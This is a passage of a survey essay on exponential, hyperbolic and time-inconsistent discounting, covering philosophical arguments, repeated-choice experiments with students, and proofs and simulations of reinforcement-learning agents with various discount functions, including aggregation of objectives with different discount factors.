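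An exponential discounter is neutral about the present in the sense that where the present falls doesn't affect how they compare two dates. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, explains this with the example of someone who dislikes cleaning gutters and has weights of 1/(1 + t), with t in days. A year ahead, cleaning them on day 365 seems only 1.003 times as bad as cleaning them on day 366, but when day 365 arrives, it seems twice as bad. For an exponential discounter, the ratio is the same on both occasions. A stricter neutrality that also ignored the gap between the two days would rule out discounting altogether.

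Both premises need restricting. Tensed neutrality conflicts with a common attitude to the past, which Derek Parfit illustrated with a patient who can't remember whether a painful operation has already happened. Many people would rather learn that they had a long operation yesterday than that they face a shorter one tomorrow. Callender suggests limiting this premise to the future. Tenseless neutrality is implausible as it stands, since people have good reason to want champagne on their birthday. He prefers to defend it by counting the birthday as part of what makes the champagne valuable and letting the discount weights depend only on delay.

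With that repair, the derivation comes close to Strotz's original theorem, in which the values also depend on the date and the weights depend on delay. The derivation adds a philosophical reason for wanting consistency, but it doesn't show that an agent whose weights depend on the date is making a mistake.

Spohn (2024), in *Indexical utility*, gives a different argument for constant discounting, based on uncertainty about what day it is. Suppose an agent with weights of 1/(1 + t), with t in days, thinks a certain date is equally likely to be today or tomorrow. Its average weight is 0.75 on that date and 0.417 on the next, a ratio of 0.56. If it knew the date was today, the ratio would be 0.50, and if it knew the date was tomorrow, 0.67. Spohn assumes that uncertainty shouldn't affect the discount from one date to the next, so the ratio must equal one of the two that the agent would use if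 it were certain. Because the ratio under uncertainty lies between those two whenever they differ, they must be the same, which makes the discount rate constant. But nothing seems wrong with using 0.56 when unsure, and an agent that does so has no reason to accept the assumption. Spohn is unsure whether the argument adds much to the older ones.

### Reasons for a rate that changes

Callender argues that non-exponential discounting is often rational, particularly for people who face serious hazards. If food and safe lodging are uncertain, steep hyperbolic discounting may be the best policy, and treating it as a character defect may reverse cause and effect. He makes a similar point about the marshmallow experiments, in which children could have a larger reward if they waited for the experimenter to return. The children didn't know how long that would take, so a child who gave up may have judged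 the situation correctly. Discounting at a constant rate doesn't guarantee prudence, since someone who spends a fortune in one weekend may be following a consistent plan.

Defenders of the exponential norm can answer that these are responses to risk. They can account for hazards in the probabilities and ageing in the values, and require a constant rate only for the discounting that remains. Callender replies that no experiment could then show that anyone violates the norm, because researchers would have to control for everything that changes with time. This is a serious problem for psychologists who want to diagnose irrational discounting, but a norm can be correct even if violations are hard to detect.

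A stronger reply is that hazards can justify a falling discount rate without justifying a change of plan. In the examples, the hyperbolic agent that learned about an unknown hazard kept its plan.

Schwarz's wine drinker wants wine today but not in ten days, because they will have had some the day before that. This violates stationarity, though there is no hazard and the person's earlier and later selves don't disagree. Koopmans's version of stationarity compares whole programmes, but this doesn't help, because the programmes start in the present and leave out what the person drank yesterday.

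The natural defence of stationarity is to compare complete histories. Fishburn and Rubinstein mention that preferring wine on a given day could mean preferring a history with wine on that day and nothing on any other. On this reading, the drinker wants the wine on either day and stationarity still holds. Schwarz objects that such preferences would apply to almost no realistic choice. The defence works only for isolated rewards, but people who plan their meals or their drinking have to care about what comes before and after.

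Another objection to the exponential norm comes from public policy. In *The Reasonableness of Nonconstant Discounting*, Harvey (1994) considers temporal consistency and economic efficiency as reasons for a constant rate, and argues that neither applies to policy choices with long-range, irreversible effects. Suppose a government must decide today whether to let a company mine away a mountain top. A later government with different weights may regret the decision, but it has no plan left to abandon because the mountain top is already gone.

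Harvey's argument gives a government good reason to use a falling rate for a single binding decision that can't be postponed, but not to restart the schedule each year while a decision remains open. When an irreversible step can be postponed, inconsistency may do more harm than usual. Suppose that felling a forest brings 100 in year 10 or 150 in year 11. Like the naive planner who faced the same two amounts, a naive government that restarts weights of 1/(1 + t) at each decision will plan to wait until year 11 but then fell the forest in year 10, and no later government can undo that.

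### Why time consistency has the better claim

Stationarity and time invariance both fail in the wine example and in the case of the unknown hazard, although nobody in either case has made a mistake. Time consistency holds in both. There are also counterexamples to time consistency as a requirement of rationality, but they involve new information or a change of taste. Callender remarks, for example, that someone who buys a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago seems more strange than rational.

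The norm is more plausible with those cases excluded. It then requires an agent to rank the same dated outcomes the same way over time, provided it has learned nothing new and its tastes haven't changed in ways it failed to foresee. Callender allows something close to this for short periods. Someone who sets an alarm at night will be much the same person in the morning and will still want their income, so Callender accepts that exponential discounting is the right policy in that case.

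A person who violates the restricted norm changes their mind only because one of the outcomes has come closer. The norm doesn't settle which self is right, so overruling the morning self needs a further reason, such as a judgement that sleepiness distorts its preferences. A government's later self may also be a different group of people, as in Webb's model, and they may not accept that they are obliged to agree with their predecessors.

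Nor does the norm require exponential weights, since an agent with fixed-date hyperbolic weights satisfies it too.

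## Experiments that test people's consistency over time

Most discounting experiments question people on only one occasion, so they can reveal static reversals but not dynamic ones. Keren and Roelofsma (1995), for example, offered people a choice between a smaller payment and a larger one four weeks later. When the smaller payment was immediate, 82 per cent chose it, but when it was 26 weeks away, only 37 per cent did. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) object that such results don't show that anyone would abandon a plan. People who doubt that later payments will arrive may give the same answers and still keep their plans, like the agent that learned from an offer still being available.

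Stationary answers don't guarantee consistency either, because a person's patience may change. To observe a dynamic reversal, an experimenter has to offer the same person the same dated payments again later.

### Three switching points

Halevy did this in weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia. The students had to attend anyway, so a later payment took no more trouble to collect than an immediate one. They filled in lists that set 100 dollars against a payment one week later, which rose from 99 to 110 dollars in one-dollar steps. The line at which a student switches to the later payment shows the smallest amount that makes the wait worthwhile. Each student gave three of these switching points:

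- **x₁**, asked in week 0: 100 dollars now, or more in week 1.
- **x₂**, asked in week 0: 100 dollars in week 4, or more in week 5.
- **x₃**, asked in week 4: the same two payments, the first of which is now immediate.

Stationary choices give x₁ = x₂, time-invariant choices give x₁ = x₃, and consistent choices give x₂ = x₃. Present bias within one sitting makes x₁ larger than x₂. If a student planned to wait but then wants the money at once, x₃ is larger than x₂.

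Halevy paid a few students according to one of their 100-dollar choices and the rest according to similar lists with a tenth of the amounts. For the payments in weeks 4 and 5, a coin toss decided whether the early or the late choice counted. The students knew this, so they had a reason to take both choices seriously. But knowing about the coin toss might also have led them to give matching answers so that it wouldn't matter. Halevy therefore ran a robustness treatment three years later, in which students knew only that the experiment had a second part. That part took place in week 5, and only the late choice counted.

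The table classifies the 117 students in the main experiment and the 59 in the robustness treatment by their answers on the 100-dollar lists.

| Properties of the choices | Main experiment | Robustness treatment |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Consistent only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| Stationary only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Time invariant only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

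About 48 per cent of students were consistent in the main experiment and 42 per cent in the robustness treatment, so matching answers to avoid the coin toss can't explain much of the consistency. These figures count even a one-dollar difference as a violation. Allowing a one-dollar margin of error raises the shares to 60 and 56 per cent, and halves the group with none of the properties in the main experiment.

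Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents with delay-based weights belong in the "time invariance only" row. Only 12 students in the main experiment were in that row, and 3 of them showed present bias. The other 9 wanted more compensation for waiting when both payments were in the future. In the robustness treatment, 5 of the 6 students in that row showed present bias, but they were a small part of the sample.

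### What one sitting predicts

A static reversal is some evidence that a person will be inconsistent over time. In the main experiment, 71 per cent of the students with non-stationary answers were inconsistent, compared with 38 per cent of those with stationary answers. In the robustness treatment, the figures were 88 and 35 per cent.

Answers from one sitting were much worse at identifying the students who would give in to an immediate payment. In the main experiment, 37 students wanted more compensation for waiting in week 4 than they had in week 0. Eighteen of them had given stationary answers in week 0, and Halevy's counts imply that at most 14 had shown present bias then, so a test in week 0 alone would have missed at least 23. It would also have wrongly flagged 8 of the 22 students who showed present bias in week 0, because those 8 were consistent over time.

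When the time came, 37 students had become less willing to wait and 24 had become more willing. Halevy couldn't reject the hypothesis that the two changes were equally common.

### Perceived risk and shortage of cash

Halevy suggests that the 15 students who were consistent but not stationary may have been responding to risk. Some may have distrusted the experimenter at first. Others may have expected to miss more tutorials towards the end of term, which makes waiting a week late in term less attractive. Students of either kind will keep their plans if events turn out as they expected. Of the 15, 8 showed present bias and 7 showed the reverse.

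There is some indirect evidence that trust mattered. Halevy divided each tutorial group into two waves. The second took part a week after the first and had seen some classmates receive their money. In the second wave, 68 per cent of the stationary students were consistent, against 27 per cent of the non-stationary ones. In the first wave the figures were 52 and 33 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Seeing the payments may have removed some doubts about being paid, so that a larger share of the remaining static reversals had causes that also make people inconsistent. However, the two waves' average switching points didn't differ significantly, though they might have if doubt had been widespread.

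A shortage of cash could explain the choices of another group. In the main experiment, 25 students refused every later payment, even 110 dollars, on at least one of the lists that offered 100 dollars immediately. They included 18 of the 37 who became less willing to wait. A stable present bias would have made all 25 equally impatient on both occasions, but only 4 were. This fits a temporary need for money, though Halevy infers the need from the choices themselves. Without these 25 students, the consistent share rises to 55 per cent. Even then, 15 of the 53 students with stationary answers were inconsistent, and neither explanation accounts for them.

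### Changes of mind in both directions

Read and colleagues also questioned people repeatedly and found no tendency to give in to the earlier payment. In their first experiment, 128 people answered on four consecutive Tuesdays. On the first Tuesday they made four choices, each between a payment and one pound more a week later. The first choice was between 20 pounds within a day and 21 pounds in a week. On each later Tuesday they chose again between the payments still to come.

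On the first Tuesday, 47 per cent took the immediate 20 pounds, but only 38 or 39 per cent took the sooner payment in each of the three later pairs. This is the usual static reversal. When the sooner payment in those three pairs became immediate, 41, 37 and 39 per cent took it, almost the same as before. So the group showed present bias within one sitting but didn't become more impatient as the payments approached.

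In the second experiment, 201 Americans chose between a 20-dollar gift certificate in three weeks and a 21-dollar one two weeks after that. Three weeks later, they had an unexpected chance to choose again. The researchers worked around the clock so that anyone who wanted the 20-dollar certificate would have it within an hour. Nineteen people switched to the earlier certificate and 20 to the later one.

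Earlier studies had found large effects in opposite directions. Ainslie and Haendel offered patients in an addiction programme 25 per cent more money for waiting from Friday to Monday, and let them revise their choice on the Friday. Sayman and Öncüler gave similar choices to business students. Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers a week in advance whether they wanted fruit or junk food, and asked again when the snack arrived. The table shows how often people changed their minds in each study, with junk food treated as the sooner reward.

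| Study | Switched to the sooner reward | Switched to the later reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel (1983), money | 26 | 4 |
| Sayman and Öncüler (2009), money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | 19 | 20 |
| Read and van Leeuwen (1998), snacks | 70 | 5 |

Read and colleagues suspect that people in the two earlier money studies influenced one another. Patients may have encouraged each other to have money for the weekend, while business students may have talked each other into choosing the better return. The patients could also learn that their first choice wasn't binding, so they may not have thought hard about it. In the two new experiments, people chose alone and had no reason to think they could revise their choices. From the combined results, Read and colleagues estimate that between 43 and 58 per cent of switches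 in such a setting are to the sooner reward. This leaves room for a small present bias but rules out one as strong as in the snack study.

### Money and effort

Some economists think these experiments should not offer money, because models of discounting are about consumption, and a person can receive money on one day and spend it on another. Someone who can borrow at a low interest rate should take 110 dollars next week over 100 today, however impatient they are, and borrow if they want to spend now. Their choice therefore depends on the interest rate they face and not on their discount weights.

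Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided this problem by asking 102 people at Berkeley when they wanted to do tedious work. The tasks were copying blurry Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris, and each took a little under a minute. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3, at rates that sometimes meant less total work if they worked early and sometimes if they worked late. In week 2 they divided them again. A random draw then picked one division from either week, and the participants had to carry it out. They did some compulsory tasks before every decision, so they knew how boring the work was, and they received 100 dollars at the end whatever division they had chosen.

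Participants assigned about 9 per cent more tasks to the earlier date when they chose a week ahead than when they chose on the date itself. The same people showed almost no present bias when they divided cash payments between dates.

Augenblick and colleagues later offered to make participants' early divisions of work more likely to count. When this was free, 59 per cent accepted, though they weren't willing to pay for it. The people who accepted were those who had put work off, which suggests that present bias was the reason they did so. A person who foresees present bias will want to be bound, whereas someone who postpones work because of an unexpected deadline has reason to want flexibility, and someone who answers at random has no reason to prefer the early answer.

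Halevy objects to two features of the design. Participants made their first decisions in a laboratory and the later ones online, so the setting changed along with the date. The random draw also added risk, which might have caused the inconsistency by itself, since other experiments had shown that risk affects how people divide rewards between dates. According to Halevy, when Augenblick and colleagues ran a replication without the uneven risks, planned and actual work differed significantly only if postponing work carried a high penalty.

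Reddinger (2025) tested the effect of risk directly. Workers divided thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, either two days in advance or just before starting. Present bias was far greater when the decision was certain to count than when a random draw determined whether it counted. This supports Halevy's view that risk matters in such experiments, but it suggests that a random draw hides present bias about work. The result doesn't answer the objection about the change of place.

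### Patience that changes from week to week

Halevy's three switching points make it possible to split any inconsistency into two parts:

x₃ − x₂ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₁ − x₂).

The first part is the change in a person's answer to the same question, about an immediate payment and one a week later. The second part is the static reversal. In Halevy's main experiment, x₁, x₂ and x₃ averaged $103.68, $104.21 and $104.92. In week 4, students wanted $0.71 more for waiting a week than they had wanted when asked in advance (x₃ − x₂). The first part of this difference was $1.24 (x₃ − x₁), and the second was −$0.53 (x₁ − x₂), the opposite of present bias. In the robustness treatment, the first part made up $1.14 of the $1.20 difference. It was the only one of these differences that was statistically significant in either experiment.

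It is hard to tell a steady change from random variation with only two sittings. In *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, Wiegand (2026) reports questioning 153 students up to seven times over twelve weeks, in a study with Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway. The students chose between tickets for an earlier and a later drawing for $300, and each ticket added 1 in 100,000 to the chance of winning. Because the prize was always the same, the choices didn't depend on how quickly extra money loses value for a given student. The design therefore avoids the problem in Fishburn and Rubinstein's theorem that a researcher can't measure δ without knowing the value function.

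The 79 students who answered every survey became less patient over the twelve weeks. In the first survey, a ticket for a drawing two weeks away was worth 0.969 of a ticket for an immediate one, and in the last survey it was worth 0.941. Within a single survey, students discounted the later of two drawings about equally whether or not the earlier one was immediate. But when the earlier drawing in a pair became immediate, they discounted the later one significantly more than they had two weeks before.

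Wiegand calculates that changes in patience account for 72 per cent of the inconsistency. A standard analysis would have missed this. Wiegand also fitted quasi-hyperbolic weights to the same data without allowing for such changes and estimated β at 0.97, which looks like a slight but statistically significant present bias.

Wiegand also fitted a discount function that can produce all five of the types that follow from Halevy's proposition. The weight that a person deciding in week τ gives to week t is

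D(τ, t) = δ^((t^μ − τ^μ)^η / γ^τ).

If μ, η and γ are all 1, the model reduces to ordinary exponential discounting. Changing only η gives non-exponential weights that depend only on delay. Changing only μ gives weights that vary with the date but keep the same ratios as time passes, so the person is consistent. Changing only γ gives an exponential discounter whose rate rises or falls from week to week. The estimate of γ for the students as a group was 0.94, which alone would double the discount rate in about eleven weeks.

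Individual students differed a great deal. Of the 72 for whom the estimation worked, 35 per cent were best described by weights that depend only on delay, 18 per cent by an exponential rate that changes with the date, and only 3 per cent by fixed exponential discounting. The largest group, 38 per cent, had none of the three properties. So the usual models of present bias may suit about a third of these students, although for most students the best model was only slightly better than the next.

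Random mistakes can make individual answers differ, but they wouldn't produce a steady trend. Dropout doesn't seem to explain the trend either, because the students who left didn't discount differently from those who stayed. Wiegand nevertheless doubts that people in general become less patient at this rate. The trend may be specific to these students and those months, or answering the same questions every two weeks may have caused it.

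### Why preferences moved

Holloway (2024), in *Essays on Human Behavior*, looked for causes in the same experiment. In each survey, students also answered questions about money worries, recent bills, food and stress. Students who felt financially secure were more patient on average, but changes in a student's finances or stress during the study had no measurable effect on how they discounted. This is at most weak evidence against Halevy's explanation that some students were short of cash. The chance of winning 300 dollars with 242 tickets was less than a quarter of one per cent, so choosing the earlier drawing would hardly help anyone pay a bill.

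Holloway found that students who described their patience as stable had changed less than the others. But they gave this description in the last survey, so they may have been recalling their earlier answers rather than reporting a trait they already knew about.

In their second experiment, Read and colleagues asked people to explain their choices. One woman had switched to the immediate certificate because she had just resigned from her job and wanted something to cheer her up. Another had remembered that her husband's birthday was coming. Their circumstances or their knowledge had changed, so these reversals are not evidence about their discount weights. Read and colleagues add that people can picture a need today more easily than one next month, so reasons like these may regularly favour the present.

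In a 1984 study, many women who had planned to give birth without anaesthesia changed their minds during labour. Researchers often cite this as evidence of hyperbolic discounting. But Read and colleagues point out that almost all the women who changed their minds were first-time mothers, who may not have known how painful labour would be. If hyperbolic discounting were the cause, mothers who had given birth before should have changed their minds too.

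An experimenter can't use switching points alone to tell these causes apart, whether the subject is a student or a software agent. An x₃ above x₂ could come from an unpaid bill, lost trust, a change in patience or a hyperbola that restarts at each decision, so the experimenter has to measure or control the other possible causes. The snack study did this for hunger. People switched from fruit to junk food even when they were equally hungry, or equally full, on both occasions, so a change in hunger can't be the whole explanation. Read and colleagues suspect that being able to eat the snack at once aroused a craving for it. If so, the junk food became temporarily more attractive, and people need not have discounted the benefits of fruit any differently.

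## Proofs and simulations for programmed learning agents

A researcher studying a program instead of a person can set its discount weights, give it a complete description of its environment and read its plan at every step. If the program then abandons the plan, the cause must be the discount weights or the software.

Most of these programs are reinforcement-learning agents. At each step, such an agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its designer chooses how much weight the agent gives to later rewards.

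### Always meaning to stop at the next step

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which badly chosen discount weights leave an agent with no reward at all. At each step the agent can stop and collect a reward, or carry on and collect nothing. Stopping pays 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and no weight to anything later.

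At the first step, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step. It carries on, meaning to stop next time. At the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and carries on again. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent never collects anything.

An exponential discounter does stop. With δ = 0.95, stopping at the third, fourth or fifth step is worth 0.677, 0.686 or 0.679 respectively at the outset. The agent therefore plans to stop at the fourth step, and it follows that plan and collects 4/5.

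Hyperbolic weights don't cause endless postponement here, even if they restart at every step. An agent with k = 0.05 also plans to stop at the fourth step and does so. It will wait one step only for a reward at least 5 per cent larger, and after the fourth step the reward grows more slowly than that. The two-step agent doesn't discount a one-step delay, so it keeps waiting as long as the reward grows at all.

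Programs that play chess and similar games often search a fixed number of moves ahead, so they have a moving horizon of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter remark that this seldom seems to harm the programs' play, presumably because few strategic games reward postponement in this way.

### How much a small inconsistency can cost

A computer stores discount weights with rounding errors, so even an exponential agent may be very slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on the harm. They measure it as regret, which is the value of the best plan minus the value of what the agent actually does, both judged by the weights at the first step. Their bound is

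regret ≤ ε + D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T − 1, T).

Here D(j, k) is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights that the agent uses at steps j and k, over all dates from the later step onwards. T is the step by which the best plan has at most ε of its value still to come.

Suppose an exponential agent with δ = 0.99 can earn at most 1 per step, so no plan is worth more than 100. It attaches its weights to dates, and rounding changes them by at most 0.0001 in total from one step to the next. After about 917 steps, all later rewards together are worth less than 0.01. The changes up to that point add up to at most 0.092, so the first and last sets of weights also differ by at most 0.092. The regret is therefore at most about 0.19 out of a possible 100.

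Small changes in the discount weights can still do great harm if the environment exploits each one. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives equal weight to every future step up to a last one, but no weight to the current step. At any step, it can start a stream of rewards of nearly 1 each, and a stream that starts one step later gives very slightly higher rewards. The agent always prefers to wait until the next step, because the reward it misses now has no weight. Only one date's weight changes at each step, yet over a hundred steps the agent collects a total reward of about 1 instead of nearly 100. The changes are harmless only if their total is small compared with what the agent could gain.

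### Planning around later changes

An agent that knows how its discount weights will change can plan as a sophisticated person does, treating its later selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium policy always exists in their setting, even when the task never ends and outcomes are partly random. Under such a policy, no single self can do better by its own weights if all the others follow it.

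In the postponement example, an agent that looks two steps ahead has two equilibrium policies, one that stops at odd-numbered steps and one that stops at even-numbered steps. Under the second policy, the agent carries on at odd steps because it expects to stop at the next step for a larger reward. It stops at even steps because, if it carried on, its next self would carry on too, and the reward would come too late to count.

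The first self would choose the even-numbered policy, which brings 2/3 at the second step instead of 1/2 at once. But by the same reasoning, the second self would switch to the odd-numbered policy to get 3/4 at the third step. If every self may choose the equilibrium afresh, the agent again postpones forever. Lattimore and Hutter say that how the selves would settle on one policy is surprisingly understudied, and they regard this problem as another reason to give agents consistent weights.

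Equilibrium policies are also hard to compute. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) develops a method for tasks that never end, in which the agent gets a small bonus for acting partly at random. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) studies agents that learn an equilibrium by trial and error in continuous time, and describes progress in this area as very limited so far.

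### Simulated agents with different discount curves

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested some of this theory in a simple simulated world. At every step, the agent could either take a reward of 4, which sent it back to the start, or work towards a reward of 1,000 that arrived after six consecutive steps of work. The agent knew exactly how this world worked, so it had nothing to learn. It planned by sampling possible futures, usually up to ten steps ahead, and each run lasted 200 steps.

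| Weights | Behaviour | Total reward | Steps that broke the previous step's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, factor 0.4 or less | always takes the 4 | 792 | 0 |
| Exponential, factor 0.6 or more | always works for the 1,000 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, κ below 1.8 | always takes the 4 | 792 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | always takes the 4, always plans to start work next | 792 | 200 |
| Hyperbolic, κ above 1.8 | always works for the 1,000 | 33,000 | 0 |
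| Power, fixed dates, β = 1.01 | takes the 4 for about 100 steps, then increasingly works for the 1,000 | 15,412 | 0 |

The hyperbolic agents restarted their discount weights at every step, but they broke their plans at only one of the eleven values of κ. At the other ten, the agent was either too impatient to ever plan to work or patient enough to start at once. The test for a broken plan compared each action only with the plan made one step earlier, so it could have missed departures from older plans.

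The parameter values in the table are less reliable than the general pattern. The paper gives the hyperbolic weight as 1/(1 + κt), so a larger κ should make the agent less patient, not more. Under that formula, every agent tested should have gone straight for the 1,000. Procrastination would appear at κ = 10, for example, where starting work now is worth 1,000/51 = 19.6 and taking the 4 first is worth 4 + 1,000/61 = 20.4. The power agent's long impatient phase is also puzzling, because its weights make the 1,000 worth about 164 at the first step. The imperfect search or the software may have delayed the switch.

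### Patience that grows with age

Power discounting gives a reward on date t the weight 1/t^β, with β above 1. These are Harvey's weights for relative timing preferences, counting the agent's first step as period 1. The agent never restarts the count, so it is dynamically consistent.

The agent nevertheless becomes more patient as it ages. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) measures patience by the effective horizon, the number of upcoming steps that contain all but a chosen fraction of the remaining discount weight. If the fraction is one half, an exponential agent with δ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 69 steps at any age. With power discounting, the horizon grows in proportion to age, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* also shows. For the same fraction and β = 2, the horizon is about 100 steps at step 100 and about 1,000 steps at step 1,000.

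Suppose someone offers the agent with β = 2 the same choice on every date: 1 unit now, or 2 units three steps later. On date 7 the smaller reward is worth 1/49 = 0.0204 and the larger one 2/100 = 0.0200, so the agent takes the smaller. On date 8 they are worth 1/64 = 0.0156 and 2/121 = 0.0165, so it waits, as it does on every later date. An observer who saw it take the smaller reward seven times and then begin to wait might conclude that its priorities had shifted, but it was following a single plan that it could have written down on date 1.

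Power discounting is useful when the designer doesn't know how far ahead the agent will need to look. Its disadvantage is that the agent neglects distant rewards early on, and it can't make up for this later if its early choices were irreversible.

### Two objectives with different discount factors

Designers often give an agent more than one objective, or want it to serve several people. Suppose an agent weights two objectives equally at the start, and discounts the first by a factor of 0.5 per step and the second by 0.9.

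Like the two-member group choosing between rewards on day 10 and day 11, this agent can keep its plans only if the split between its objectives changes. After five steps, the first objective's discount weight has fallen to 0.5^5 = 0.031 and the second's to 0.9^5 = 0.590, so the consistent split is about 5 to 95. If the agent weights them 50 to 50 again, it requires one unit of the second objective for each unit of the first it gives up, although at the start it planned to accept anything above 0.053 units.

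Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, prove the general rule. If each objective i has its own constant discount factor δᵢ, a weighted sum of the objectives is consistent exactly when the weights at step τ are

wᵢ(τ) = wᵢ(0)·δᵢ^τ / Σⱼ wⱼ(0)·δⱼ^τ.

In the example, the split moves from 50–50 to 36–64 after one step, 5–95 after five and 0.3–99.7 after ten. Keeping the weights constant makes the combined preferences time invariant but inconsistent, unless all the discount factors are equal.

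The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv had concluded, more pessimistically, that a group of people who discount at different rates must be inconsistent unless one member dictates its choices. The central fact in their work, as *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) explains, is that a weighted average of different exponential curves shows present bias. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* similarly reports that a group's preferences can both be stationary and leave no mutual gains unused only if all members have the same discount rate.

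Millner and Heal reply that Jackson and Yariv define consistency as stationarity together with time invariance, the same confusion that led to the false rule about exponential discounting. A group whose members have different discount rates can still be consistent if it gives up time invariance.

Millner and Heal show that the shift to 5–95 is consistent with weighting the two objectives equally, though it looks unfair to the impatient one. Suppose the agent scores each objective over the whole run, including past steps, and discounts everything back to step 0. If it gives these scores equal and constant weights, it makes exactly the same choices as it would with weights that move from 50–50 to 5–95 on the remaining steps. The impatient objective has little influence at step 5 because it placed most of its value on the first few steps, when it had more influence. Millner and Heal find this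 reasoning persuasive for a group whose members stay the same, but they think time invariance is more realistic between generations, since people born later had no share in the early benefits.

### Rewards that depend on history

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies this problem to the design of learning agents. The paper's example has an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play brings 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work brings 0.3 and has a factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values together, with these results:

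| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The agent plays at the first step, planning to work from then on. Its situation is unchanged at the second step, so it faces the same table and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans. Each objective is discounted exponentially and is consistent on its own, and the inconsistency comes entirely from adding them with constant weights.

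With the consistent weights, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9 at the second step. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent works, as it had planned.

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that rewards are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. Pitis proves that, under this assumption, no general method of combining objectives with different discount factors can meet four requirements at once. The combined preferences must obey the usual axioms for choice under uncertainty, be consistent, and be indifferent whenever every objective is indifferent, and each objective must have some influence on them.

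Letting the reward depend on history solves this problem. It takes only one additional number per objective, which the agent multiplies at each step by that objective's discount factor, up to a common scale. The agent has to store these numbers from one step to the next. If a restart reset them to 1, the work-and-play agent would take another turn at play, even with its program and surroundings unchanged.

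Pitis doesn't think designers should always want complete consistency, because it lets the preferences of the first step determine every later choice. One alternative is to reset the numbers every N steps, which makes the agent in the example play once every N steps. Another, which Pitis calls historical discounting, gradually reduces the influence of past preferences. At each step the agent mixes the weights it has carried forward (a share of η) with its current starting weights (a share of 1 − η).

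Pitis tried this in a version of the example where the agent's tastes change over ten steps, from wanting to play immediately to valuing play only occasionally. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, a plan worth 3.200 to the first self. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105. With η = 0, it plays for five steps before settling into the same pattern, which is worth 2.635. A designer can therefore build in later departures from the first self's wishes, to allow for a change of priorities, while losing little of the original plan's value.

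### Hyperbolic agents made from exponential learners

Under exponential discounting, an agent can correct its estimate of a situation's value after every step, without waiting for the final outcome, because that value equals the next reward plus a discount factor δ times the value of the situation that follows. Under hyperbolic discounting, no single δ makes this equation hold.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, avoided this problem by training one neural network to make many exponentially discounted value estimates at once, each with its own δ. A weighted average of these estimates approximates the hyperbolic value, for the same reason that uncertainty about a constant hazard produces a hyperbola. When k = 1, the weights are equal, because averaging δ^t uniformly over δ between 0 and 1 gives 1/(1 + t).

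The first test of the method used a world with several paths, where a path of i² steps led to a reward of i. The agent faced a constant risk of dying at each step but didn't know how large that risk was. The hyperbolic agent estimated the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best exponential agent. When the true risks followed a different distribution from the one the agent assumed, the hyperbolic agent's advantage almost disappeared, with an error of 0.235 against 0.266. The agent made only one choice in each run, so it could not abandon a plan partway through.

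The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong exponential agent, in 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then built a third agent that learned the same set of estimates but acted on a single exponential estimate, and it did about as well as the hyperbolic agent. The improvement therefore came from learning over many horizons, which seems to help the network represent the game, rather than from choosing hyperbolically.

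The 2019 agent averages its estimates with the same weights at every step, so it restarts its hyperbolic discounting each time it acts. *Decoupling Time and Risk* corrects this by multiplying each estimate's weight by that estimate's discount factor δ at every step, then rescaling the weights. This is Millner and Heal's rule, applied to exponential learners instead of people. For k = 1, the corrected agent discounts the next step by a factor of 1/2 at the start and 10/11 nine steps later, while the 2019 agent always uses 1/2.

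*Decoupling Time and Risk* compares the two versions on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game. The consistent version scored higher in 39 games, with a mean improvement of 40 per cent and a median of 18 per cent. The inconsistent agent still scored lower when it was told how much time had passed. However, the consistent agent also becomes more patient as a game goes on, which may account for part of its higher scores. These results don't show that hyperbolic discounting is better than exponential discounting, because both versions used the same hyperbola.

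### Discount factors that adapt to the task

Two methods from 2026 also learn several exponential estimates at once, but they let the agent change the mixture to suit its situation. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three grid-world tasks in succession. The best single discount factor depended on the task. Collecting scattered items needed an effective horizon of 16 to 32 steps, while reaching a jackpot before it vanished and then collecting smaller rewards worked best with 128. (They define the horizon as 1/(1 − δ).)

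A small network learned how much weight to put on each estimate, and it usually shifted weight towards suitable discount factors after the task changed. On the third task it favoured unsuitable ones in five of the training runs, though the agent reached the jackpot in every run.

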